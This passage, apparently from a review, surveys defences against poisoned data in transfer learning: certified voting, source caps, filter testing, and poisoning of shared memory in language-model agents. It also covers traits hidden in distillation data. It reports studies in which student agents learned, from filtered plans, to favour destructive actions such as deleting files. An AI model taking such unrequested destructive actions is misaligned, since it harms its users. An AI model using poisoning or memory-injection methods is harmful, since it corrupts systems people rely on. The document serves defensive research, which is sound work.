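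The learner needs a value for ε only when coverage is incomplete, because it then uses ε to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues show why with a choice between two actions. In a version with round numbers, a robot has 90 records of a long route, half of them successes, and ten records of a bridge, all successes. Either the bridge always holds and the data are clean, or it always fails and an adversary altered those ten records. The data are identical in both cases, so whichever route the robot picks, its success rate will be 50 percentage points below the better route's in one of them. An agent that can still act can find out which case it is in by trying the bridge under safe conditions. It makes sense to use such trials for decisions that depend on only a few borrowed samples.

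Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Ye, Yang and colleagues go beyond linear models by weighting samples according to the learner's uncertainty about them, but they still assume a known level of corruption. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025), Tran, Nika and colleagues study environments where only s of the d features matter. If the data cover only one good policy, their bound on the shortfall grows with √(sε) instead of √(dε). When ten of 1,000 features matter, this makes the corruption term ten times smaller.

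The estimator behind that improvement is too slow to compute in general, and the regression error of the fast alternative grows with the fourth root of ε instead of the square root. With full coverage, the new corruption term can be larger than the older one. The new term scales with s√ε and the older one with √d·ε, which gives 1.0 against 0.32 for the same numbers of features and an ε of 0.01. The new bound still has the advantage of remaining meaningful when there are fewer samples than features.

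These are worst-case results, and some environments are much harder to corrupt than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an optimisation test for whether an adversary can impose a chosen policy on an agent in a linear environment by changing its rewards. The attack counts as feasible only if the total change grows more slowly than the amount of training. The paper also applies the test to linear approximations of more realistic environments, where it accurately predicted whether attacks on the originals would succeed. The test covers only false rewards, so an environment that passes could still be vulnerable to false next states.

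### Evidence on small amounts of poisoned data

Experiments confirm that a small share of false data can ruin a policy. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 1 per cent of a data set and reduced the trained agent's performance by 90 per cent. Existing methods did not detect the changes. An adversary with access to 1 per cent of the data achieved 86 per cent of the effect of one with full access.

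The result shows that a filter can admit few false samples and still be unsafe, although 1 per cent of random errors may do less harm than this attack, which was designed to cause damage. Zhou and colleagues link the damage to thin coverage of some behaviour, which fits the theory above. A target should therefore check how many samples, from how many sources, support each important decision.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that defences must go beyond simple outlier detection, and suggests robust value estimation and dynamics models that account for uncertainty. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of vetted data. It trains a classifier to distinguish this set from the main data, uses the classifier's output to weight each trajectory (the record of one episode), and imitates the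 actions in the weighted data. The method needs no knowledge of how the adversary altered the data. A target could use its own samples as the vetted set, but ten trials on a ramp would be too few to expose D.

### Certification by partition and vote

A certificate is a calculated guarantee that covers every possible alteration up to a stated size, including untried attacks. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced a practical certification method for offline reinforcement learning. They divide the trajectories into partitions, train one policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. A false trajectory can affect only the policy trained on its partition.

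Suppose that 11 policies vote on the robot's next move, with eight for the ramp and three for the longer route. Each corrupted policy can take one vote from the ramp and add one to the route, which narrows the lead by two. The vote therefore tolerates

(8 − 3) / 2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2

corrupted policies. With two switched, the ramp still wins by six to five, and with three it loses by the same margin. In general the tolerance is half the lead over the runner-up, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. Wu and colleagues count an added or deleted trajectory as one change and a replaced one as two, because the replacement may land in a different partition. A tolerance of two therefore covers two additions but only one replacement.

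Votes are sometimes close at critical moments, so voting over several recent states was also tested. In one example, six policies are split three to three between two actions, and a single changed vote could decide the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies voted 36 to 6 for the first action. A fully corrupted policy can narrow that lead of 30 by at most 14, so the combined vote tolerates two corrupted policies.

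The main experiments used two Atari games and a driving simulator. The table gives results for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with voting on the current state only. Tolerance is the number of changes to the data that would not alter the chosen action, averaged over the steps of an episode.

| Environment | Return, one policy trained on all data | Return, 50 voting policies | Tolerance, 30 policies | Tolerance, 50 policies |
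|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Breakout (bouncing a ball) | 97.6 | 60.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Highway (driving) | 28.9 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

Voting lowered the return only slightly in Freeway and Highway but by more than a third in Breakout, although the single policy's results in Breakout varied enormously between runs. Voting over four states reduced the 50-policy return to 15 in Breakout and 13 in Highway, because both games require quick changes of action. Training also takes a lot of compute, since in the Atari games each of the 50 policies received as many training epochs as a single policy would.

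The certified numbers of changes are tiny compared with the data sets. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes, or about 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway data. To tolerate changes to 7 per cent of the trajectories, the method would need about 17,000 partitions, each with about seven trajectories, and seven trajectories are probably too few to train a useful policy.

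Wu and colleagues assign each trajectory to a partition by a fixed calculation on its contents, which would scatter the 400 records from C, the crude liar, across all 11 partitions. A target that knows where its samples came from can instead put each operator's records into one partition, so that C can corrupt only one vote, however many records it sends. The target can add its own samples to every partition, because no source can alter them.

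A policy trained on one source's ramp records would choose the ramp if the rate that source reports is above the longer route's 0.50. Of the five sources, A, B, D and E vote for the ramp and C votes against it. The tolerance is one, so if at most one source is lying, honest data would have led to the same choice. If D also voted against the ramp, the vote would be three to two, and the robot would still choose correctly but without a certificate. A slightly wetter floor could then push honest source B's rate below 0.50 and reverse the result.

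The certificate therefore guarantees only that corruption did not change the decision. If most honest sources work in a different environment, their votes can still favor the wrong decision by a wide margin.

### Certification with noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, the guarantee that limits how much one record can change the probabilities of a result. They add noise during training so that no small group of records can change the resulting policy much. If the return lies between 0 and b, one version of their guarantee is

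return with altered data ≥ e^(−η) × (return with clean data − bδ)

Here η and δ describe the strength of the privacy guarantee for a given number of alterations, and η grows with that number. If the clean return is 60, b is 100, η is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the guaranteed return is 0.61 × 59.9, or about 36. This guarantee applies to the average return over the randomness of both training and the environment, so an individual policy could do worse. The calculation also works when outcomes are random or actions are continuous, unlike COPA's calculation for returns, which searches through possible action sequences.

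In Freeway, Liu and colleagues' method guarantees at least half the return when 7.17 per cent of the trajectories are altered, and they report a figure of 0.008 per cent for COPA. Much of this difference comes from the sizes of the data sets. Their Freeway data contain 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is 70. If the COPA figure refers to its original data set, 0.008 per cent is about ten. The newer method would then tolerate about seven times as many altered trajectories, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 900.

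They also compared the two methods at similar levels of clean performance. With DQN, the average action in Freeway tolerated changes to 58.7 trajectories, compared with 10.1 for COPA. The figures for Breakout were closer, at 7.6 and 6.6. In both games, the noise needed for these results lowered the clean return by about 17 per cent. If the robot pooled all its data, neither method would give it a useful guarantee against C, because C supplies 49 per cent of the samples.

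Vote counting assumes the worst about every partition that an adversary touches. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internal workings to measure the worst case for such ensembles, but only for false labels in classification. Voting may also help where no certificate applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack on a small language model with 10 per cent of its preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer) altered. When 20 models voted on each word fragment, the attack's success rate fell from 9–47 per cent to below 3 per cent. The attack came from earlier work, so the result doesn't show how well voting would resist an attack designed against it.

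### Source caps, early transfer and removal

Simple limits can reduce the harm from any source, even if the target does not know which one is lying. If the robot accepts at most 100 samples from each source, chosen at random, C's share of the pooled data falls from 49 to 20 per cent, and the pooled success rate rises from 0.41 to 0.60. A source with a fifth of the samples can move the average by at most 0.20.

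The target should cap each source's share of the samples for every action or region of the environment, as well as its total, because a source can stay within the total cap and still supply all the samples for one rare action. If only one source has data on an action or region, the cap on its share would either block learning or have no effect, so the target should treat that action or region as untested. The caps, like the comparisons between sources, should apply to operators instead of names.

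The target can also limit harm by using borrowed samples only early in training, as Sedar and colleagues do with their roadside units. If a buffer holds 1,000 borrowed samples and the target then adds 9,000 of its own, the borrowed share falls to 10 per cent. The target can then delete the borrowed samples. But it must keep trying actions that those samples made look bad, as in the earlier example of false failures on the ramp. An offline learner cannot do this, so an early cut-off protects it less.

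To remove a source later, the target needs a record of where each sample came from. The record should include the operator, the date of receipt, the original values before any correction, the checks the sample passed, and every policy trained on it. The system's operator should store these records where sources cannot edit them.

Deleting the samples does not remove what a network has already learned from them. The target has to restore a copy of the network saved before the source's first sample arrived, or start from scratch, and then retrain without that source. It should also recalculate anything that depended on the removed samples, such as classifiers, reward models and relative trust scores. If the target passed its policy or value estimates to other agents, it needs to notify them. With one partition per operator, the target would have to retrain only one of the voting policies.

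Retraining without one source at a time also shows how much each one affects the result. Leaving C out of the uncapped pool raises the robot's estimate from 0.41 to 0.72, while leaving out any other source changes it by less than 0.06. The operator can use these differences to decide which source to inspect first, but a large influence does not prove that a source is lying, since an honest source with rare and accurate information would also have one.

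### A test procedure for the filter

A fair test trains the same learner in four ways:

- with no transfer
- with every source's samples
- with the samples that the filter accepts
- with an ideal filter that knows which sources are honest

The roadside study did not include the version that uses every source's samples. All four versions should have the same amount of interaction with the environment, including any episodes the filter uses for trials. The ideal filter should exclude every corrupted source and then apply the real filter's similarity rules. Otherwise it would accept all the samples from the honest robot on the wet floor, and the real filter might outperform it.

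The tester runs each comparison with no attack, with a fixed attack, and with an adversary who knows the filter. A fixed attack makes filters easy to compare, but a designer can tune a filter to it without noticing. People who did not build the filter should therefore play the informed adversary. They should know its rules and thresholds, have a stated limit on what they can alter, and get several attempts. The tester should report the filter's worst result. These tests should run in an isolated simulator so that false samples cannot reach a working system.

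The outcome will also depend on how many samples the target has of its own and what share of the sources is corrupted. Testing targets with 10, 30, 100 and 300 samples, and corruption of 10, 30 and 50 per cent, requires 76 different training set-ups, or 760 runs with ten random seeds per set-up. The total number of sources should stay the same. The ideal filter's return will then fall as corruption rises, because fewer honest sources remain.

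The following returns are invented, for one level of own samples and one corrupted share.

| | No attack | Fixed attack | Adversary who knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Every source's samples | 78 | 45 | 52 |
| Filter | 76 | 72 | 63 |
| Ideal filter | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of available gain recovered | 73% | 60% | 15% |

Under the fixed attack, transfer could add at most 80 − 60 = 20 points. The filter adds 72 − 60 = 12, or 60 per cent of the available gain. It is 27 points better than using every sample, but 15 of those points only undo harm that the target could have avoided by learning alone. Against the informed adversary, the filter is barely better than no transfer. With no attack, it is two points worse than accepting everything.

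The percentage needs an error estimate. If each average return has a standard error of 2, the 60 per cent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The percentage also becomes meaningless when the ideal filter hardly improves on learning alone, so the tester should always report the returns themselves. The tester should also report the worst individual runs, because an average can hide one dangerous state. A certificate can complement the attack results. If it guarantees a return of 36 and the strongest attack found lowers the return to 63, the true worst case lies between the two.

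Returns alone do not show which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose 5 of 20 sources are corrupted, and the filter rejects 4 of them along with 6 of the 15 honest ones. It catches 80 per cent of the corrupted sources but also rejects 40 per cent of the honest ones. Of the 10 sources it accepts, one is corrupted. If that source sends 400 samples and the others send 100 each, 31 per cent of the accepted samples come from it. The tester should count both kinds of error by source and by sample, and list honest sources whose environments differ from the learner's separately, because the filter may be right to reject some of them.

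### Failure signs and likely causes

Several patterns in the results suggest where to look for a fault.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The filter does worse than no transfer even without an attack | It accepts mismatched sources, or it distorts outcomes by keeping mostly successes or mostly failures |
| The filter's return matches no transfer everywhere | It rejects almost everything, or the accepted samples teach the target nothing new |
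| The filter's return matches the use of every sample, even under attack | Its threshold is too loose, or the attack is too weak to test it |
| The filter stops the fixed attack but not the informed adversary | The designer tuned it to one kind of false data |
| More corrupted sources pass when one operator uses several names | The filter or its caps count names instead of operators |
| Few false samples pass, but the return drops sharply | The false samples affect an action for which the target has little other data |
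| The filter rejects more honest sources as the target's own data grow | It tests for any detectable difference, including differences too small to do harm |
| Estimated Q-values are far above the measured returns | The accepted samples contain inflated rewards or too many lucky outcomes |
| The return rises early in training and falls later | A source changed its behaviour after the target accepted it, or its environment changed |
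| The filter beats the ideal filter | The ideal filter accepts mismatched honest sources, or there are too few runs |

Most of these signs have more than one possible cause. Repeating the test with a single change, such as recomputed rewards or a lower cap, can help tell the causes apart. After changing the filter, the tester should let the informed adversary try again, because an attack that failed against the old filter may succeed against the new one.

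## When language-model agents share written experience

Agents built on language models usually share text instead of numerical samples. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and an agent can also use tools such as a web browser. After a task, the agent can save a record of the task, a short lesson or a reusable procedure as a note in memory. When a similar task comes up, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.

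### How a note differs from a sample

Suppose B, the honest source with the wet floor, writes "The ramp often fails, so take the longer route" instead of sending its 100 samples. The note doesn't include the number of attempts or successes, so the robot cannot calculate a standard error or combine the note with its own ten trials. The note also leaves out the wet floor, which B may not know is unusual.

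Written experience also has no agreed measure of distance between environments. Memory systems usually retrieve the notes whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, are most similar to the task's. This shows whether a note and a task are about the same subject. B's note would match a question about the ramp equally well whether the floor was wet or dry, and a false note would match it too.

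A learner averages a false sample with many others, but a false note can influence every later task that matches it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) contrasts this with a system without memory, where a false statement affects only one request. A note can also contain an instruction, such as to delete a file, whereas a false reward can only distort an estimate.

### How XferAgent passes notes between agents

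*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents with different software and tools share notes. Each agent keeps a local graph of its own notes, and all the agents contribute to a shared graph. Each note has a label (success or failure), an embedding, a list of contributors and a record of how tasks turned out when an agent had the note in its prompt. Links connect notes with similar embeddings, and also connect a new note to any shared notes that the agent that wrote it was using at the time.

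A successful task produces a note about what worked, and a failed one produces a warning or a check to make next time. Before sharing a note, the agent removes the original task, the final answer and the full record of its steps. This protects private information but removes evidence that another agent could use to verify the note.

The next step, reconciliation, checks whether a contributed note duplicates one in the shared graph. Unless an identifier already links the note to a shared one, the system looks for shared notes with the same label and a similarity above a threshold. If it finds none, it adds the new note, and if it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new note with the closest match only if that match's similarity exceeds the second closest's by a margin, 0.03 by default. For example, it would merge the new note if the top two similarities were 0.96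 and 0.92, but keep it separate if they were 0.96 and 0.95. A merged note keeps the names of all its contributors and a separate record of outcomes for each agent that used it.

When an agent starts a new task, routing selects shared notes for it. The agent finds the notes most similar to the task, and the system spreads relevance from them along the graph's links using a version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. This can find a useful note whose wording differs from the task's. The routing score also includes the number of other agents that contributed the note and an outcome score:

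(z + κu₀) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times other agents had the note in their prompts, z is the sum of their task scores, u₀ is a starting value, and κ is the weight of that starting value. One of the experiments set u₀ to 0.5 and κ to 2, so an unused note scores 0.5 and a note with eight successes in ten uses scores 9/12, or 0.75. The system then selects a connected group of high-scoring notes.

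Integration temporarily combines this group with relevant notes from the agent's local graph and merges duplicates. By default, the final ranking gives 60 per cent of the weight to similarity to the task and 40 per cent to past outcomes. If a note is in both graphs, the formula replaces u₀ with the other agents' score and counts only the agent's own uses, so its results gradually outweigh theirs. For example, if the others' score is 0.75 but the agent has failed all four times it used the note, the combined score is 1.5/6, or 0.25.

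After an evaluator grades the task, the system updates the record of every note in the prompt with the same task score, whether or not that note helped. The agent then writes a new note about the task.

### XferAgent's results

Li and colleagues tested the system on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and MBPP (short programming tasks). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, along with the results of two other memory systems: AgentKB, which pools notes from several agents, and ExpGraph, which organises notes in a graph.

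| Benchmark and model | Tasks | No memory | AgentKB | ExpGraph | XferAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 301 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 52.2 |
| GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B | 301 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 274 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

XferAgent did best in every row, but its lead over the next-best method was only one task in ALFWorld and two in MBPP. Its largest lead was 12 tasks, on GAIA with GPT-5.6 Luna. In that test, all five rival memory systems did worse than using no memory, so negative transfer can happen with notes as well as samples.

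Another test suggests that chance could explain much of XferAgent's 12-task lead over an agent with no memory. Li and colleagues varied two settings on 45 GAIA tasks without changing which notes the agent received, and accuracy still ranged from 47 to 58 per cent. If such variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, an 11-point swing on 45 tasks would be about 4 points on 301, roughly the size of XferAgent's lead.

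In a test of the system's parts, agents scored 50.8 per cent on GAIA using only shared notes and 46.8 per cent using only local notes. These figures suggest that shared experience contributed more, although Li and colleagues write that local experience did.

Two further experiments show larger gains that are harder to interpret. In the first, accuracy rose from 40 to 55 per cent as the number of contributing agents grew from two to eight, but the number of practice tasks used to produce the notes also rose, from 40 to 160. In the second, agents made three passes through the same 165 tasks, and the share solved at least once rose from 56 to 75 per cent. Repeated attempts would raise that share even without memory, and the comparison without memory had only one pass.

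### Usefulness is not honesty

| What XferAgent measures | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| Similarity between two notes | Whether either is true |
| Relevance to the task | Whether the advice is safe to follow |
| Outcomes of tasks that used the note | Whether the note caused them |
| Number of contributing agents | Whether they are independent and honest |

None of these measures tests whether a contributor is trustworthy. The system uses its record of who contributed each note to count contributors, so two names controlled by one operator would count as two.

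Outcome scores come closest to a trust check, but they don't fully protect against a corrupted source. When the system scores a note for an agent, it excludes that agent's own results but includes the contributor's. An evaluator supplied the results in the experiments, but if agents reported their own, a corrupted source could inflate them, as it could inflate the selection signals in EF-OnTL.

The system also gives little-used notes a bonus so that agents will try them. With the ALFWorld settings and 100 recorded uses across all notes, this bonus would raise an unused note's score from 0.5 to the maximum of 1, while the note with eight successes in ten uses would reach only 0.92. The bonus helps agents discover good notes, but it also gives an untested note from an unknown source an early advantage.

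Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that a shared memory can keep a malicious insider's records because the team's task succeeded, and that auditing only partly reduces the harm. Success is therefore evidence that a record was useful, but it does not help to identify honest authors if dishonest agents complete the task equally often.

In experiments reported in *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks on a memory that scored notes only by usefulness succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, no less often than when the memory kept every note. Adding a score for each note's origin reduced the success rate of attacks that spread between agents from over 60 per cent to 3 per cent. The protection weakened when the attacker could forge a note's origin.

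### Defences for shared memory

A defence can check a note when the agent stores it, when the agent retrieves it or just before the agent acts on it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) classifies defences by these stages and adds that some designs combine several.

Karunanidhi tested defences at the first two stages in Aegis, his own company's memory system. He added ordinary-looking false statements to LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. In one, a user had 15 playlists instead of the true 20. They made up only 1.2 per cent of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

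Aegis screens the content of each note before storing it. In a separate test, it caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions but none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not solve this, because a screen that examines only the text generally cannot determine whether a factual claim is true.

Aegis also ranks notes at retrieval by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for the channel each note arrived through. Under the default settings, the channel score could overcome a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

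Giving more weight to a note's channel when ranking notes raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent when most untrusted notes were harmless and the correct answers came from trusted channels. When the correct answers came through untrusted channels, accuracy fell to 4 per cent. An untrusted note lost 0.245 from its score and similarity could add at most 0.45, so an untrusted note could outrank a trusted one only if its similarity was about 0.54 higher. No note containing the right answer had that large a lead on any of the 120 questions.

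The problem is especially serious for agents that learn from one another. Aegis labels notes from other agents as untrusted, so its stronger setting could exclude most of what an agent would otherwise borrow. Karunanidhi suggests using provenance (the record of a note's origin) to limit each kind of source's share of the retrieved set. This limit would work like the source caps described earlier, but he has not built it. His attack also did not adapt to the defence, so an adversary who knew the ranking rule could do more damage.

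All these defences need accurate origin labels, which an agent can lose when it summarises. If it reads an untrusted web page and writes its own summary, the memory may record the agent as the source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore attaches a lasting origin label when the agent first stores the information. Karunanidhi reports that this design reduced attack success to zero without losing legitimate uses of the memory. An accurate label doesn't show that the source was honest, so a malicious insider with a genuine label could still get past the defence.

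*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets a note's trust to the lower of two scores, one for its origin and one for its content. A confident-sounding note with a content score of 0.9 would get a trust score of 0.3 if its source scored 0.3. The original source's score still limits trust when a trusted agent passes the information on. XferAgent already links each new note to the shared notes its author was using, but uses these links only to find relevant notes. An operator could also use them to find every note that might be based on a false claim.

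Agreement between records can help if the sources are independent, but not if one false note led several honest agents to write similar ones. Quarantine is safer for notes that the agent cannot yet check. The robot could hold B's advice in quarantine until it had tried the ramp a few more times. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends recording the origin of each entry so that the memory can demote or isolate notes from untrusted sources. Asking sources to include counts and conditions with their notes would also let the robot use the numerical comparisons described earlier.

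### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An agent's operator can delete a note from the agent's memory, but distillation changes the student's weights (its adjustable numbers).

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues described an unexpected side effect of training one model on another's output. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as number sequences. They then filtered out references to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the same trait.

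Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They generated 30,000 number sequences per teacher, filtered them and trained each student on 10,000. They trained a control student on sequences from the same model without the preference. They then asked both students neutral questions about their favourites.

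The replication confirmed the general effect. In an extension to politicians, the student whose teacher had been told to prefer Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student based on Qwen2.5-7B. But the effect varied widely. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, chess moves transferred preferences less strongly than numbers did, and the model Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

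The number sequences showed little sign of the preference. In one case, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Why a shared base model matters

The clearest cases of subliminal learning involve a teacher and student that start from the same base model, with identical weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect does not appear when they start from different base models.

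A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why this could matter. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for owls is w₂. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its w₂ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the number output. The two weights affect this output equally, so training raises each to 0.05, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls.

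A student from another base model might use only w₁ to produce numbers. It could match the teacher by raising w₁ to 0.1, and its preference for owls would not change.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a general theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher and student share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The argument is short if training minimises squared error. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let J describe how the outputs on the training data change with each weight. The student's step is then approximately

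ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, whatever the training data are about. The theorem does not guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the trait.

It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many of the experiments only changed its prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. A model's vector was most reliable at predicting number sequences from that same model. Vectors from OLMo made predictions of Qwen's sequences worse, which helps explain why preferences rarely transfer between models.

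Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small matrices added to the model while leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without it. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. The danger therefore depends on conditions that an operator can partly control, although low-rank training is common because it needs fewer computing resources.

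### Unsafe habits in agent records

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a more dangerous trait could pass through records of agents' work. They trained a teacher to favour destructive actions, such as deleting files, and had it write plans for safe tasks that did not require deletion. They discarded every plan that contained words related to deletion or named a destructive tool, then trained students on the rest.

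On 100 ambiguous tasks, students built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model. The rates for the three training runs varied widely, at 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent.

Some of this increase came from distillation itself. Control students, whose teacher was trained on similar tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials. In a simulation where agents could investigate before acting, 33.9 per cent of the biased students' episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control students and 6.4 per cent for the untrained model.

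An additional filter, in which another language model checked every plan, removed only one plan, and the average rate of destructive first actions did not fall. Dang and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that the first filter may itself have created a signal of the bias. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans, so the mix of tasks left in the data could reveal the bias even if every remaining plan was harmless.

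Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's provided incomplete protection. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent, although one of the three runs fell below the untrained rate. The experiment had no matching control for this pair, so generic effects of distillation may explain the rise.

### Filtering by content and by source

A content filter checks whether each record looks harmful. It can fail in subliminal learning because the signal may lie in small patterns across many harmless-looking records, or in which records pass the filter. A source filter that excluded the biased teacher would also reject its safe plans, so the student would never train on the hidden signal.

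To use a source filter, the operator has to know which model produced each record and have a reason to distrust that model. Dang and colleagues recommend testing teachers and students on ambiguous tasks and treating a model's training history as part of its safety record. If a teacher learned from another model's outputs, that history should include the other model. Without evidence against the teacher, a source filter would accept its data, just as a content filter would.

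*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) makes these checks more important. It found that hidden traits passed between model families and survived 11 defences applied to the data, so it recommends combining provenance with audits of the data and the trained model.

Source labels can also help when the operator does not know which source is bad. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train a separate teacher on each source's data and use the teachers together to write new training examples. One version of the method takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

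Suppose one teacher gives "panda", "eagle" and "dog" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The consensus method takes the lowest value for each word (0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) and rescales these to sum to 1, giving 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Averaging would give 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, so each teacher's own preference would still strongly influence the result. In the experiments by Narang and colleagues, the consensus method suppressed unwanted traits while keeping skills the sources shared.

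The method assumes that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted trait. It fails if several sources got their data from the same biased teacher, because the teacher's bias would then look like a shared skill.

Egan and colleagues consider the case where all the data come from one teacher. They train a copy of the base model on each of several data sets from that teacher and compare the resulting changes in weights. A hidden trait should appear with nearly the same strength each time, while changes related to the tasks should vary. When changes in different directions vary independently, their method in effect divides the average change in each direction by the variance of the change in that direction.

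For example, three data sets might change a skill by 1, 3 and 5 units and a hidden trait by 0.55, 0.40 and 0.55. The average change in the skill is six times larger, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 1.1 for the skill and 100 for the trait. In tests on animal preferences, the method found the hidden traits without their being specified in advance, and removing them had almost no effect on task performance. The method always returns a direction, even if no harmful trait exists, so the operator has to amplify that direction and see how the model's behaviour changes.
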